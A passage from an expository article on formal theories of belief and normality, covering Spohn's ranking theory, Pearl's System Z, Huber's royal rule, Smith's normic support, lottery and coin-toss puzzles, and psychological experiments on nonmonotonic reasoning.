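Spohn's rule also removes the other two faults. If Sophia learns on Monday evening that she only dreamt the forecast, she can apply the rule to "there was no such forecast" with firmness 2 and get Monday's ranks back. Spohn proved that the order of two pieces of news makes no difference when she has no prior view that links them. In her own case it makes a small difference. If she had learned about the dry Tuesday before the forecast, she would have ended with the same beliefs, but her disbelief that she misheard would have had degree 13 instead of 11. The order can matter because *n* fixes how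 firmly she believes the news afterwards. In a variant by Prakash Shenoy, the number is how much the evidence shifts her ranks, and the order never matters because the shifts add up.

The rule does not explain where the firmness comes from. Spohn holds that experience causes it and that standards of rationality apply only to how the person's other beliefs adjust. This seems right for seeing the weather, but it means Sophia can use the theory to settle her question only after she has put a number on how well she heard.

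### How can anyone measure a rank?

Unless a rank of 7 means something beyond "more than 6", the difference between the two hosts rests on arbitrary numbers. Huber defines the unit of rank by sources that a person regards as independent and only just reliable. Her degree of disbelief in A is the smallest number of such sources that would have to vouch for A before she stopped disbelieving it. On Monday, it would take seven of them to make Sophia stop disbelieving that forecasts sometimes fail. Huber admits that real informants are neither independent nor equally reliable, and he treats the minimally reliable source as a theoretical unit for expressing the reliability of others. Using this unit, he proved that a person's beliefs remain consistent and closed under logical consequence through any finite series of experiences exactly when her degrees of disbelief obey the ranking laws and she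 revises them by rules such as Spohn's.

Another method measures ranks from how people give up beliefs. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, observes that giving up a belief requires no choice of firmness. A person who gives up A sets the firmness *n* to 0 and ends up with no view on A, so her ranking function alone determines what she believes after giving up several beliefs in succession.

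The two dinner hosts show how this reveals distances. Each hears news that makes her suspend judgment about whether Ann will come, and then news that makes her do the same about Bob. Does she still believe that at least one guest will come?

- The first host gives up her belief about Ann by moving the worlds without Ann up by 2. "Only Bob" goes to 0 and "neither" to 2. To give up her belief about Bob, she moves the worlds without him up by 1. "Only Ann" goes to 0 and "neither" to 1. She still disbelieves "neither", so she still expects at least one guest.
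- The second host moves the worlds without Ann up by 3, which puts "neither" at 1. She then moves the worlds without Bob up by 1, which puts "neither" at 0 and "only Ann" at 1. She no longer expects at least one guest, but she does believe that if Ann comes, Bob will too.

Which belief survives therefore shows whether the rank of "neither" is more or less than the sum of the ranks of "only Ann" and "only Bob", which amounts to comparing two differences between ranks. In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Matthias Hild and Spohn (2008) apply the standard mathematics of measuring by differences to such comparisons. Provided there are enough propositions to compare, the pattern in which a person gives up beliefs determines all her ranks up to multiplication by a constant. It therefore makes sense to say that she holds one belief twice as firmly as another, but not,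 without some further standard, that a rank of 3 represents the same firmness for her as for someone else.

Spohn compares this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which led economists to accept numerical utilities by deriving them from preferences. The derivation of ranks is limited in a similar way. It works for a person who gives up beliefs in the pattern that ranking theory prescribes, but it does not establish whether anyone follows that pattern.

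### Ranks from a list of defaults

Huber stipulated Sophia's Monday ranks for his example. Pearl's System Z (1990) computes ranks from a list of defaults. A world violates the default "if A, normally B" when A is true in it and B is false. Layer 0 contains every default that some world confirms, by making both A and B true, without violating anything on the list. The procedure then removes these defaults and repeats the test on the rest to find layer 1, and so on. A world that violates nothing gets rank 0. Any other world gets one more than the highest layer among the defaults it violates.

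The defaults "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" fall into two layers. A flying sparrow confirms "birds fly" and violates nothing, so that default belongs to layer 0. The two penguin defaults fail the test because any world that confirms either of them contains a penguin. If the penguin is a bird that does not fly, it violates "birds fly". Otherwise it violates one of the penguin defaults. Once "birds fly" is removed, a penguin that is a bird and does not fly confirms both remaining defaults, so they form layer 1.

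| World | Defaults it violates | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| a flying sparrow; a dog; a bat | none | 0 |
| a sparrow that does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| a penguin that does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| a flying penguin | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| a penguin that is not a bird | penguins are birds | 2 |

Given that Tweety is a bird, flying has rank 0 and not flying has rank 1, so Tweety flies. Given that Tweety is a penguin, not flying has rank 1 − 1 = 0 and flying has rank 2 − 1 = 1, so Tweety does not fly.

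These are the lowest ranks that satisfy all three defaults, so each world is as normal as the defaults permit. System Z therefore supports the inference from "birds fly" to "male birds fly", which System P does not. A male sparrow that flies violates no default and has rank 0, while one that does not fly has rank 1.

The fault appears when the list also contains "birds have wings", which belongs to layer 0. An ordinary penguin has rank 1 because it violates "birds fly". A penguin that neither flies nor has wings violates two defaults, but it also has rank 1, because both defaults are in layer 0 and only the highest layer counts. System Z therefore does not let us infer that penguins have wings or any other typical feature of birds. Rational closure has the same fault, since the two methods yield the same conclusions.

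Adding up violations avoids this. Suppose each violated bird default adds 1 to a world's rank and each violated penguin default adds 2. A winged penguin that does not fly then has rank 1 and a wingless one has rank 2, so penguins normally have wings. Flying penguins have rank 2, so all the original defaults still hold. Lehmann's 1995 method also implies that penguins normally have wings. The amounts have to be chosen with care, because if violating a penguin default also added only 1, flying and flightless penguins would tie, and the ranking would no longer satisfy the whole list.

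### Disbelief and abnormality

System Z's ranks measure how far a world departs from a list of defaults, while Sophia's measure how strongly she disbelieves something. When someone in Cairo wakes up to snow, she stops disbelieving in it and its rank for her drops to 0, but snow in Cairo is as abnormal as it was the day before. Degrees of disbelief belong to one person at one time and change with evidence, whereas seeing an abnormal thing happen does not make it normal. For the same reason, a person with no false beliefs always has the actual world at rank 0, even though the actual world can be quite abnormal.

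Spohn and Huber connect the two in opposite directions. Spohn, in *The Laws of Belief* (2012), begins with belief and treats the necessities people find in nature as something they get by making features of their own beliefs objective. Huber (2023), in *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, takes claims about what is normal to be true or false in their own right and asks how they should guide belief. His answer is the royal rule. If a person supposes that A is abnormal to degree *n*, and supposes nothing else that bears on A, she should disbelieve A to degree *n*. In symbols, with *r* for abnormality and R for her degrees of disbelief before she has any evidence,

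R(A | *r*(A) = *n* and E) = *n*

where E may be any further information that is purely about what is normal. For example, on the supposition that rain tomorrow would be abnormal, she should believe that it will not rain, and the more abnormal the rain, the more firmly she should believe this. If she also supposes that it will in fact rain, the rule no longer applies, because that information overrides anything about normality. Huber modelled the rule on David Lewis's principle that a person's confidence in an event should match what she takes its objective chance to be.

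The rule also covers someone who is unsure what is normal. Suppose she believes that rain would be abnormal to degree 3, but disbelieves only to degree 1 that its degree of abnormality is 0. Rain together with the first possibility has rank 0 + 3 = 3, and rain together with the second has rank 1 + 0 = 1. The rank of rain is the lower of these, so her doubt about what is normal means she should disbelieve in rain only to degree 1, not 3.

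Huber defends the royal rule by comparing two friends, Ida and Bay, who both correctly believe that if Tweety is a bird, Tweety normally flies. Ida follows the rule and expects Tweety to fly if it is a bird, but Bay does not. Suppose they learn that Tweety is a bird. If Ida is then wrong about whether Tweety can fly, the situation is abnormal, and the more firmly she holds her false belief, the more abnormal it is. Bay can be wrong even when the situation is normal. Huber proved that obeying the rule is both necessary and sufficient for limiting one's errors in this way. However, he separates normality from statistics, so abnormal situations need not be rare, and Ida has no guarantee that she will be wrong less often than Bay. Someone who cares only about how often she is wrong would need a further argument that abnormal situations seldom come up.

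Huber also restricts the rule to the descriptive sense of "normal". This restriction is necessary because in Keller's town, where most drivers run the red light, doing so is abnormal in the sense that it is wrong, but nobody who knows the town should disbelieve that the next driver will do it. Bear and Knobe found that people's ordinary judgments of what is normal shift towards the ideal. If someone took her degrees of abnormality directly from such judgments and followed the royal rule, she would expect people to watch less television than she thinks they do.

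Huber also uses the royal rule to argue that degrees of abnormality obey the ranking laws. If a person takes for granted everything about what is normal in some world, then by the royal rule her degree of disbelief in each proposition equals its degree of abnormality there. If her degrees of disbelief ought to obey the ranking laws, so must the degrees of abnormality, and any two worlds are comparable. This would settle the dispute over incomparable worlds in favour of ranked orderings. But the argument assumes that abnormality comes in numerical degrees, which Halpern and Hitchcock need not accept. If no number measures how abnormal a healthy penguin is compared with a sparrow with a broken wing, then the supposition that the penguin's abnormality equals *n* is false for every *n*, and the royal rule gives no guidance about it.

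## How does normality differ from probability?

Probability theory already assigns numbers to propositions, so anyone who wants to grade abnormality needs a reason not to use it. Ranks and probabilities combine by different rules, which give different results when a person faces many small risks at once.

### Two sets of rules

| | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Certain truth | 1 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 0 | ∞ |
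| A or B, if they exclude each other | P(A) + P(B) | the lower of κ(A) and κ(B) |
| A and B | P(A) × P(B \| A) | κ(A) + κ(B \| A) |
| B, supposing A | P(A ∧ B) ÷ P(A) | κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A) |
| A and its negation | the two sum to 1 | at least one is 0 |

A high rank means strong disbelief, so ranks run in the opposite direction from probabilities. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, translates probability into ranks by replacing sums with minima, products with sums, and quotients with differences. Almost every theorem about probability then becomes a theorem about ranks. Bayes' theorem, for example, becomes κ(A | B) = κ(B | A) + κ(A) − κ(B).

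Suppose a woman disbelieves to degree 5 that her house is on fire. Her smoke alarm would certainly sound in a fire, so its sounding has rank 0 given a fire. Its sounding has rank 3 given no fire. The rank of the alarm's sounding is the lower of 5 + 0 and 0 + 3, which is 3. When she hears it, the rank of a fire falls to 0 + 5 − 3 = 2, and she still believes that there is no fire. If a second, independent alarm of the same kind also sounds, the two together have rank 6 without a fire and rank 5 with one. The rank of a fire falls to 0, the rank of no fire rises to 1, and she now believes that her house is on fire.

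The economist G. L. S. Shackle used the minimum rule in 1949 for what he called potential surprise. He later considered summing degrees of surprise for conjunctions but rejected the idea, and Spohn points out that Shackle never found a satisfactory account of surprise on a supposition. Without such an account, a theory cannot describe how hearing an alarm should change someone's mind.

The last row of the table shows another difference. If rain has a probability of 0.3, dry weather must have a probability of 0.7, but if rain has rank 0, dry weather can have any rank. If both have rank 0, the ranks don't distinguish a person who knows that the chances are even from one who knows nothing about the weather. Ranks are also easier to assign to infinitely many possibilities. As Huber notes, there is always a ranking function that gives every consistent proposition a finite rank, whereas a probability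 measure sometimes has to give probability 0 to things that could happen, such as a dart landing on one exact point.

### Ranks as powers of a small number

Goldszmidt and Pearl read a rank as an order of magnitude, so a world of rank *n* has a probability of roughly ε<sup>*n*</sup>, where ε is a small number. This explains both rules. Ranks add because multiplying ε<sup>2</sup> by ε<sup>3</sup> gives ε<sup>5</sup>. A sum such as ε + ε<sup>3</sup> takes the lower rank because its second term hardly matters.

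The first dinner host ranked "both guests come" at 0, "only Ann" at 1, "only Bob" at 2 and "neither" at 4. With ε = 0.01, the three worlds with an absence have probabilities of about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001. They sum to 0.01010001, which is close to ε and so matches the rank of 1 for "someone stays away". If Ann stays away, the probability that Bob does too is 0.00000001 ÷ 0.00010001, or about ε<sup>2</sup>, which matches the conditional rank of 2.

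The match fails when there are many worlds. If a hundred worlds each have probability 0.01 and rank 1, together they have probability 1 but still rank 1, because a set of worlds takes the lowest rank among its members. With a smaller ε, it takes more worlds to cause the problem, but the match is perfect only if ε is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. A believed proposition would then have a probability infinitesimally short of 1. Spohn rejects this as an account of belief because he would bet his life on something that probable but not on most of what he believes. He admits that he does not know how ranks and probabilities are related and recommends developing the two theories separately until someone finds a convincing account.

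### A lottery and a machine

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Suppose someone believes whatever has a probability of at least 99 per cent. She believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she also believes that one of them will win. These beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Raising the threshold to 99.99 per cent does not solve it, because the same problem arises in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

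A ranking function avoids the conflict. Nothing distinguishes the thousand possible outcomes, so they all get the same rank, which must be 0 because at least one outcome must have rank 0. "Ticket 7 wins" and "ticket 7 loses" therefore both have rank 0, and she has no belief about whether ticket 7 will win. But her ranks would be the same if there were only two tickets. If the prize is $500, a ticket's expected value is 50 cents, which can't be calculated from her ranks.

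Suppose a machine has 1,000 independent parts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing this year. The chance that they all last is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. If each failure has rank 1, "some part fails" also has rank 1, because its rank is the lowest of the individual ranks. The owner therefore believes that no part will fail as firmly as she believes that part 7 won't, and the same would be true with a million parts. If she instead assigned rank 0 to "some part fails", the failure of at least one particular part would have to have rank 0 too. If the parts are all alike, she would then no longer believe of any part that it will last.

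Each ticket wins, and each part fails, with the same probability of 0.1 per cent. But the machine has a possible world in which no part fails, while some ticket wins in every world of the lottery. The world with no failures is 999 times as probable as the world in which only part 7 fails, so it makes sense to rank it as more normal. Under the minimum rule, it then makes no difference that there are a thousand worlds with a single failure, which together are about as probable as the world with none.

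The lottery example supports using ranks to model outright belief, at least for anyone who thinks that a person's beliefs should all be able to be true together. Probability is better for the machine example and for any decision that depends on how risks accumulate, since an owner who acted on her ranks would keep no spare parts.

### What calls for explanation

If the ticket and the part differ in normality, normality must depend on something besides their shared probability of 0.1 per cent. The philosopher Martin Smith proposes that a situation is abnormal when it calls for special explanation. In *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), he imagines that a random number generator sets the background colour of his computer. One value in a million makes it red, and the others make it blue. He switches the computer on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the generator, walks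 in and sees a blue screen.

Smith's evidence about the generator that sets a screen's colour makes it 99.9999 per cent likely that the screen is blue. Bruce's evidence from looking at the screen gives a lower probability, since he could be hallucinating or a coloured light could be shining on it. Yet Smith thinks that Bruce is entitled to believe outright that the screen is blue, while he himself should believe only that it very probably is. If Bruce is wrong, something must have interfered with his eyes or the lighting, whereas if Smith is wrong, the generator produced its one red value, which needs no more explanation than any of the blue ones.

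Something can be normal in this sense without being frequent. Suppose roadworks have delayed Tim for weeks, and without them he would get home by six every day. People still say that he would normally be home by six, because the roadworks explain each late arrival, whereas an arrival by six would need no explanation.

Smith calls the relation between Bruce's evidence and his belief normic support. Evidence E normically supports a claim P if some world where E and P are both true is more normal than every world where E is true and P is false. In a ranked ordering, "if E, normally P" holds under the same condition. Smith therefore keeps the formal model and adds a view about what makes one world less normal than another.

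On this view, if the owner of the machine knows only that each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, as randomly as in a lottery, then a failure needs no special explanation. It has rank 0, and she has no belief about whether any given part will fail. But suppose an inspector has examined each part and found it sound, and that he misjudges one part in a thousand, always for some reason such as bad light or a worn gauge. Her evidence now normically supports that each part is sound, and therefore that they all are, even though the chance of at least one bad part is again about 63 per cent. Smith's account therefore solves the problem for purely statistical evidence but not for inspections, testimony or perception.

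### A hundred heads

Most people would say that if a hundred fair coins are tossed, they won't all land heads, but few would rule out a particular jumbled sequence beginning HTTHTHTTTH, although it is just as improbable, at 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* compares three theories of what a person may believe here.

If someone tossing 100 fair coins may believe whatever is probable enough, she may believe of each sequence of heads and tails that it won't occur, and the lottery paradox arises. With a threshold of 90 per cent, she may also believe that at least 44 coins will land heads, that at most 56 will, and that the number won't be exactly 50. Smith finds this combination of predictions arbitrary. On his own account, she isn't permitted to rule out any sequence, because no result of fair tosses calls for more explanation than another. On Goodman and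 Salow's account, which comes closest to common sense, she may rule out a sequence only if it is sufficiently less normal than another. If a sequence is more normal the more likely its number of heads is, she may believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads and nothing stronger.

Smith has two objections to this last result. Suppose the hundred coins decide a lottery, and each ticket has its own sequence. One player's ticket has a sequence with 59 heads, and Bruce's has one with 58. If she believes there will be at most 58 heads, she believes her ticket will lose but not that Bruce's will, so she ought to be willing to pay him to swap. That would be irrational, since the tickets are equally likely to win.

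The other objection is that paint on the coins can change which sequence counts as extreme. Suppose each coin has a yellow dot on one side, placed so that every dot lands face up in the jumbled sequence. If someone counts dots instead of heads, the jumbled sequence becomes the extreme one and a hundred heads becomes unremarkable. Learning about the dots shouldn't change what she believes about how the coins will land. Goodman and Salow can reply that what she may believe depends on whether heads or dots are under discussion, but Smith thinks that even this gives the paint too much influence.

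Smith's own position also has drawbacks. On his view, a person is allowed to believe that a hundred coin tosses will almost certainly not all land heads, but not that they won't all land heads. Random errors in a thermometer behave much like coin tosses, so the same reasoning may also rule out beliefs based on ordinary measurements. Smith concludes only tentatively that his position has the best balance of advantages and drawbacks.

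Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with 92 heads in a row, and Smith (2017), in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, agrees with Guildenstern that the run should cause no surprise. A reply on a personal blog, *How surprising is it to throw 92 heads in a row?* (2017), appeals to what the players know in advance about the coins. A calculation shows why such prior information matters. Fair coins produce 92 heads with a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>28</sup>. Even if the chance that someone had rigged the coins to land heads every time was only one in a billion before the game, the odds after the run are about five billion billion to one that they are rigged. Any particular jumbled sequence is just as improbable with fair coins, but it is no evidence of rigging.

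Smith's argument holds given his assumption that the coins are fair. But if fairness is in question, ranks handle the evidence badly. Suppose "the coins are rigged" has rank 3 and every sequence of fair tosses has rank 0, as Smith's account requires. After 92 heads, "rigged" still has rank 3 − 0 = 3, and even a million heads would not lower it. To learn from the run, a person would have to give a long run of heads a higher rank than a jumbled sequence even for fair coins, and Smith's account provides no reason to do so.

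### Likely or normal?

Even if Smith has described a real difference, a critic can ask why it matters. The blog post *Justification and Explanatory Normalcy* (2013) argues that beliefs that are very likely to be true serve us better than beliefs that are normally true. In a high-stakes decision, its author would rather have a mistake be unlikely than excusable. If Bruce's eyes mislead him about a screen once in 10,000 times, relying on them produces a hundred times as many errors as relying on Smith's generator. The post concludes that courts should rely less on eyewitnesses and more on statistics.

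Smith's answer, which the post quotes, is that "if error could not be excused, then belief cannot be permitted." If a belief turns out false even though the evidence normically supported it, some malfunction, deceit or other interference must be to blame, and the error is excusable. If someone relies on the odds to conclude that a lottery ticket has lost, and it has won, she can blame only the way she formed the belief, so her error is not excusable.

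This does not explain why excusable errors are better than rare ones. Smith has a stronger reply in *What Else Justification Could Be*, where he separates believing that something is true from believing that it is very probable. A person can refuse to believe that the screen is blue, believe that it is 99.9999 per cent likely to be blue, and bet accordingly. Smith can therefore let probability guide the high-stakes decision. The remaining dispute is whether outright belief serves any purpose once probabilities are available, and the critic suspects that it doesn't.

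Other philosophers keep outright belief but tie it to probability. McGlynn, in *Justification as ‘Would-Be’ Knowledge*, argues against Smith that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it likely enough, and that this view gives plausible verdicts about lottery beliefs. Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, replies to views of this kind without assuming that combining justified beliefs always yields another justified belief.

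### What people say about lottery tickets

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems natural to say, so several have surveyed the public. Turri and Friedman found in 2014 that about 90 per cent of participants denied that someone can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost, but about 80 per cent thought the person could justifiably believe it.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, recruited 500 people online and kept 437 valid responses. In their first survey, Harry believes that his lottery ticket has lost. Participants judged this belief justified in 83 per cent of answers when he knew only that the chance of winning was 1 in 14 million, and in 96 per cent when he had watched the winning numbers on television. The figure was 89 per cent when he had watched them and then learned that presenters read out the wrong numbers one time in a million.

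The second survey asked also whether Harry *knows* that his ticket has lost, and stated that it had.

| What Harry has to go on | Justified | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of winning | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 14 million | 89% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 million | 89% | 17% |
| 1 in 10<sup>80</sup> | 97% | 17% |
| A reliable report that the Mafia rigged the draw, leaving 1 in 100 million | 92% | 24% |

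The smallest and largest lotteries went to different groups of about 80 people each. Longer odds made people more likely to call the belief justified but no more likely to call it knowledge. The Mafia story raised the knowledge figure, although Harry's chance was the same as in the plain lottery two rows above. But results for such stories vary. Friedman and Turri found a rise from 14 to 35 per cent in one study and no rise in an earlier one.

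These answers count against normic support as an account of what people mean by "justified", since a large majority accept a belief that Smith, who co-wrote the study, considers unjustified. One suggested explanation was that people hear "the ticket has lost" as "the ticket has probably lost". To test this, Ebert and colleagues first asked some participants about the "very likely" version, to make the difference obvious. Doing so had no detectable effect, as 82 per cent of this group accepted the belief based on odds alone, compared with 84 per cent of the others.

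The answers about knowledge fit Smith's account better, because they do not vary with the odds but do vary with the story told about how the draw went. But nobody in these surveys rated how abnormal a winning ticket would be, so the results do not show that normality produces the pattern. In later experiments, which Douven summarises in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Turri again found that the type of information a person has affects whether others say she knows that a ticket lost. Ebert, Smith and Durbach explore a pluralist view on which people have two notions of risk, one based on probability and one on normality.

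### Plausibility measures

Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern built a framework that covers both probabilities and ranks. In it, a plausibility measure gives each set of worlds a value. The values need not be numbers, and some may be incomparable. The empty set must have the lowest value and the set of all worlds the highest, and a set must be at least as plausible as any set it contains. Probabilities satisfy these conditions, and so do ranks if ∞ counts as the lowest value and 0 as the highest. A partial ordering of worlds can also generate a plausibility measure, so the framework includes normality orderings.

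Calculating with plausibilities requires one operation for combining alternatives and another for combining the plausibility of a condition with the plausibility of something given that condition. For probabilities these are addition and multiplication, and for ranks they are taking the minimum and addition. Halpern and Hitchcock use this shared structure to represent normality orderings compactly with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which. A probability distribution over 50 yes/no variables takes more than 10<sup>15</sup> numbers to write out. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, 400 are enough, because three yes/no variables have eight combinations of values and each variable needs one probability per combination. Ranks may need 800, because the rank of "yes" does not determine the rank of "no".

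The framework also isolates the property that probabilities lack in the lottery. Suppose "if A, normally B" means that A with B is more plausible than A without B. Friedman and Halpern proved that System P is then valid exactly when the measure meets one main condition and a minor one about impossible propositions. The main condition applies to any three mutually exclusive propositions X, Y and Z. If "X or Y" is more plausible than Z, and "X or Z" is more plausible than Y, then X must be more plausible than "Y or Z".

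If "X or Z" has a lower rank than Y, and "X or Y" has a lower rank than Z, then X always has a lower rank than "Y or Z", because neither Y nor Z can have the lowest rank of the three. Probabilities can violate the corresponding condition. In a fair lottery with three tickets, "ticket 1 or 2 wins" is more probable than "ticket 3 wins", by two thirds to one third, and "ticket 1 or 3 wins" is more probable than "ticket 2 wins" by the same margin. But "ticket 1 wins" is less probable than "ticket 2 or 3 wins". If "normally" meant "more probably than not", ticket 3 would normally lose and ticket 2 would normally lose, but it would not be the case that both normally lose, which violates the rule And. Some probability distributions do meet the condition, such as one that gives three outcomes 90, 9 and 1 per cent, because each outcome is more probable than all the less probable ones put together.

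## Do people reason about exceptions as these models require?

System P, with or without rational monotonicity, describes the conclusions someone with a normality ordering would draw. Since about 2000, psychologists have tested whether people with no training in logic draw the same conclusions, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

### Vegetarians, lawyers and smokers

Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, in *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, asked 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse 46 questions about strangers supposedly taken from a phone book. For example, the students rated how possible it was that Simon A. was a vegetarian who enjoyed bullfights, and how possible it was that he was a vegetarian who did not. They marked each answer on a line from "not at all possible" to "entirely possible". If a student rated the second as more possible,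 the researchers counted that student as accepting that vegetarians normally don't enjoy bullfights.

They then checked whether the defaults each student accepted were coherent. For cautious monotonicity, they checked whether students who thought that lawyers normally earn a lot, and normally don't dye their hair red, also thought that high-earning lawyers normally don't dye their hair red. They also tested a rule called cut, which follows from System P and lets a reasoner drop a condition she expects to hold anyway. For example, if smokers normally carry a light, and smokers who carry a light rarely ask for one, then smokers rarely ask for one.

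The researchers measured how strongly accepting a rule's premises was linked to accepting its conclusion, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The link was 0.55 for And, 0.49 for Or, 0.36 for rational monotonicity, 0.32 for cut, 0.29 for cautious monotonicity and 0.22 for right weakening. All six links were statistically significant, but most were modest. These results don't show that anyone used the rules, since a student can believe that rich lawyers don't dye their hair red simply because few people do.

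The method could not test left logical equivalence. Students counted as treating "vegetarian" and "person who doesn't eat meat" as equivalent only if they marked both a meat-eating vegetarian and a non-vegetarian who eats no meat as completely impossible. None of the 88 students accepted both the premises and the conclusion.

The journal version, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* (2002), reports that cut held for one set of sentences and failed for another, and describes rational monotonicity as only "plausibly supported". The students' judgments also fitted plain monotonicity, the rule of classical logic that System P rejects, in one of three examples. People's knowledge of lawyers or smokers evidently mattered as much as the form of the argument.

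### Percentages instead of "normally"

Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007), in *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*, replaced the vague word "normally" with percentages. They ran four experiments with students in Salzburg and analysed the answers of 154. In one problem, 89 per cent of the guests at a prom wear glasses and 91 per cent wear a black suit. Students had to say what percentage of the guests with glasses wear a black suit, and could give a single figure or a range. Out of 100 guests, nine have no black suit. Even if all nine wear glasses, 80 of the 89 guests with glasses wear a black suit, so the answer lies between 90 and 100 per cent.

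This is a numerical version of cautious monotonicity. On average, 52 per cent of the 19 students given such problems answered within the correct range. Pfeifer and Kleiter compare this with a guessing rate of one in six, because an answer can relate to the correct range in six ways. But in ten of the fourteen problems the range extended to 100 per cent, which leaves only three ways, so the guessing rate for those problems should be one in three.

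Another 20 students learned only how many guests wore black suits. Nothing follows from this about whether the guests with glasses wore black suits, since they could all be among the nine guests who did not. More than half of these students correctly put the lower limit at 1 per cent or less, but more than half also copied their upper limit from the figure in the question. Only 27 per cent of answers covered nearly the whole scale.

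In later experiments, 55 and 66 per cent of answers to cut problems were in the correct range. Right weakening was easier. When told that 70 per cent of a town's inhabitants own a blue Volkswagen, 33 of 35 students saw that at least 70 per cent own a blue car.

Students had the most trouble with chaining. Suppose 89 per cent of the cars in a car park are blue and 91 per cent of blue cars have grey tyre caps. Nothing follows about the tyre caps in the car park, because its blue cars may be among the exceptions. Yet 46 per cent of answers were a single figure, and 62 per cent fell within the range that would be correct on the cut reading, where the 91 per cent refers to the blue cars in this car park. Pfeifer and Kleiter suggest that students heard the second statement that way, as they might in conversation. Pfeifer and Kleiter's last experiment stated explicitly that the second figure covered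 a whole ski resort and not just one cable car, but this didn't help. Another possible reason is that the cut reading is easier to work with because it reduces a problem with three properties to one with two.

Earlier, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005), in *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning*, used percentages to test And, Or and left logical equivalence. Almost every student got left logical equivalence right, although no student in Toulouse had met the test for it. In *Towards a Mental Probability Logic* (2005), they argue that their results support nonmonotonic reasoning as a description of how people think.

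The results give less support to normality orderings than this suggests. If 60 per cent of guests wear glasses and 60 per cent wear a black suit, the share who wear both can be anything from 20 to 60 per cent. A student who answers 30 per cent is right. But if "normally" means "more often than not", the And rule requires her to conclude that guests normally wear both, and she has not. A person can answer these problems well by understanding proportions, without ranking any worlds.

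### The word "normally"

Kuhnmünch and Ragni (2014), in *Can Formal Non-monotonic Systems Properly Describe Human Reasoning?*, tested how people reason with the word "normally" when the content is unfamiliar. They asked 26 students in Freiburg to imagine a factory that makes figures of various shapes, colours and patterns. A typical problem stated that the green figures are normally checkered and the circular figures are normally green. Students had to decide whether anything followed with certainty and, if so, assemble the conclusion from a set of phrases.

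Across 24 problems, 58 per cent of the students' answers agreed with the formal systems. For problems with a valid conclusion, this agreement is more impressive than it may seem, because guessing would seldom produce the right conclusion. But only about a fifth of the students drew the conclusion that cautious monotonicity allows, and 46 per cent chained defaults, which System P forbids.

Kuhnmünch and Ragni also found that 20 of the 26 students treated "the circular figures are not normally green" and "the circular figures normally are not green" as equivalent. These differ in a normality ordering. If half the most normal circular figures are green, the first is true and the second false. The confusion matters for rational monotonicity, which has a premise such as "it is not the case that lawyers normally don't speak Italian". Someone who moves the "not" past "normally" will take this to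 mean that lawyers normally do speak Italian. That turns the rule into cautious monotonicity, so an experiment that tests rational monotonicity in words may be testing a different rule.

| Rule | Da Silva Neves and colleagues: link between premises and conclusion | Pfeifer and Kleiter: answers in the correct range | Kuhnmünch and Ragni: students who drew the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.55 | over half | 73% |
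| Or | 0.49 | fairly good agreement | 71% |
| Cut | 0.32 | 55% and 66% | no clear majority |
| Cautious monotonicity | 0.29 | 52% | about a fifth |
| Right weakening | 0.22 | 87% or more | no clear majority |
| Left logical equivalence | not testable | nearly all | no clear majority |
| Rational monotonicity | 0.36 | not tested | no clear majority |

The And and Or rules do fairly well under all three methods, but cautious monotonicity does not. *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies* (Benferhat, Bonnefon and da Silva Neves, 2005) reports tests of 13 inference patterns that again supported System P as a whole, though Pfeifer and Kleiter consider the data on cautious and rational monotonicity inconclusive. The tests also supported property inheritance, by which an exceptional kind keeps the other ordinary traits of its class, as when people infer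 that penguins have wings. System Z blocks that inference, which counts against it as a description of human reasoning.

### Fitting ranks to inferences

Possibility judgments like those of the Toulouse students follow the same mathematics as ranks. But in the handbook chapter *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn report that nobody has tested the theory directly by asking people how strongly they disbelieve things. They add that people find it awkward to express a belief as disbelief in its opposite. A scale without an upper limit also has no natural place for "fairly sure". Ranks can in principle be measured by having people give up one belief after another, but no experimenter has made this a standard method, as psychologists have done with bets for measuring probability.

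Researchers have fitted ranks to the inferences people draw from a sentence of the form "if A, then B". These experiments usually test four inferences, each of which corresponds to a comparison between two worlds. A lower rank means a more normal world.

| Inference | A person draws it if |
|---|---|
| A, so B | κ(A ∧ B) < κ(A ∧ ¬B) |
| not B, so not A | κ(¬A ∧ ¬B) < κ(A ∧ ¬B) |
| B, so A | κ(A ∧ B) < κ(¬A ∧ B) |
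| not A, so not B | κ(¬A ∧ ¬B) < κ(¬A ∧ B) |

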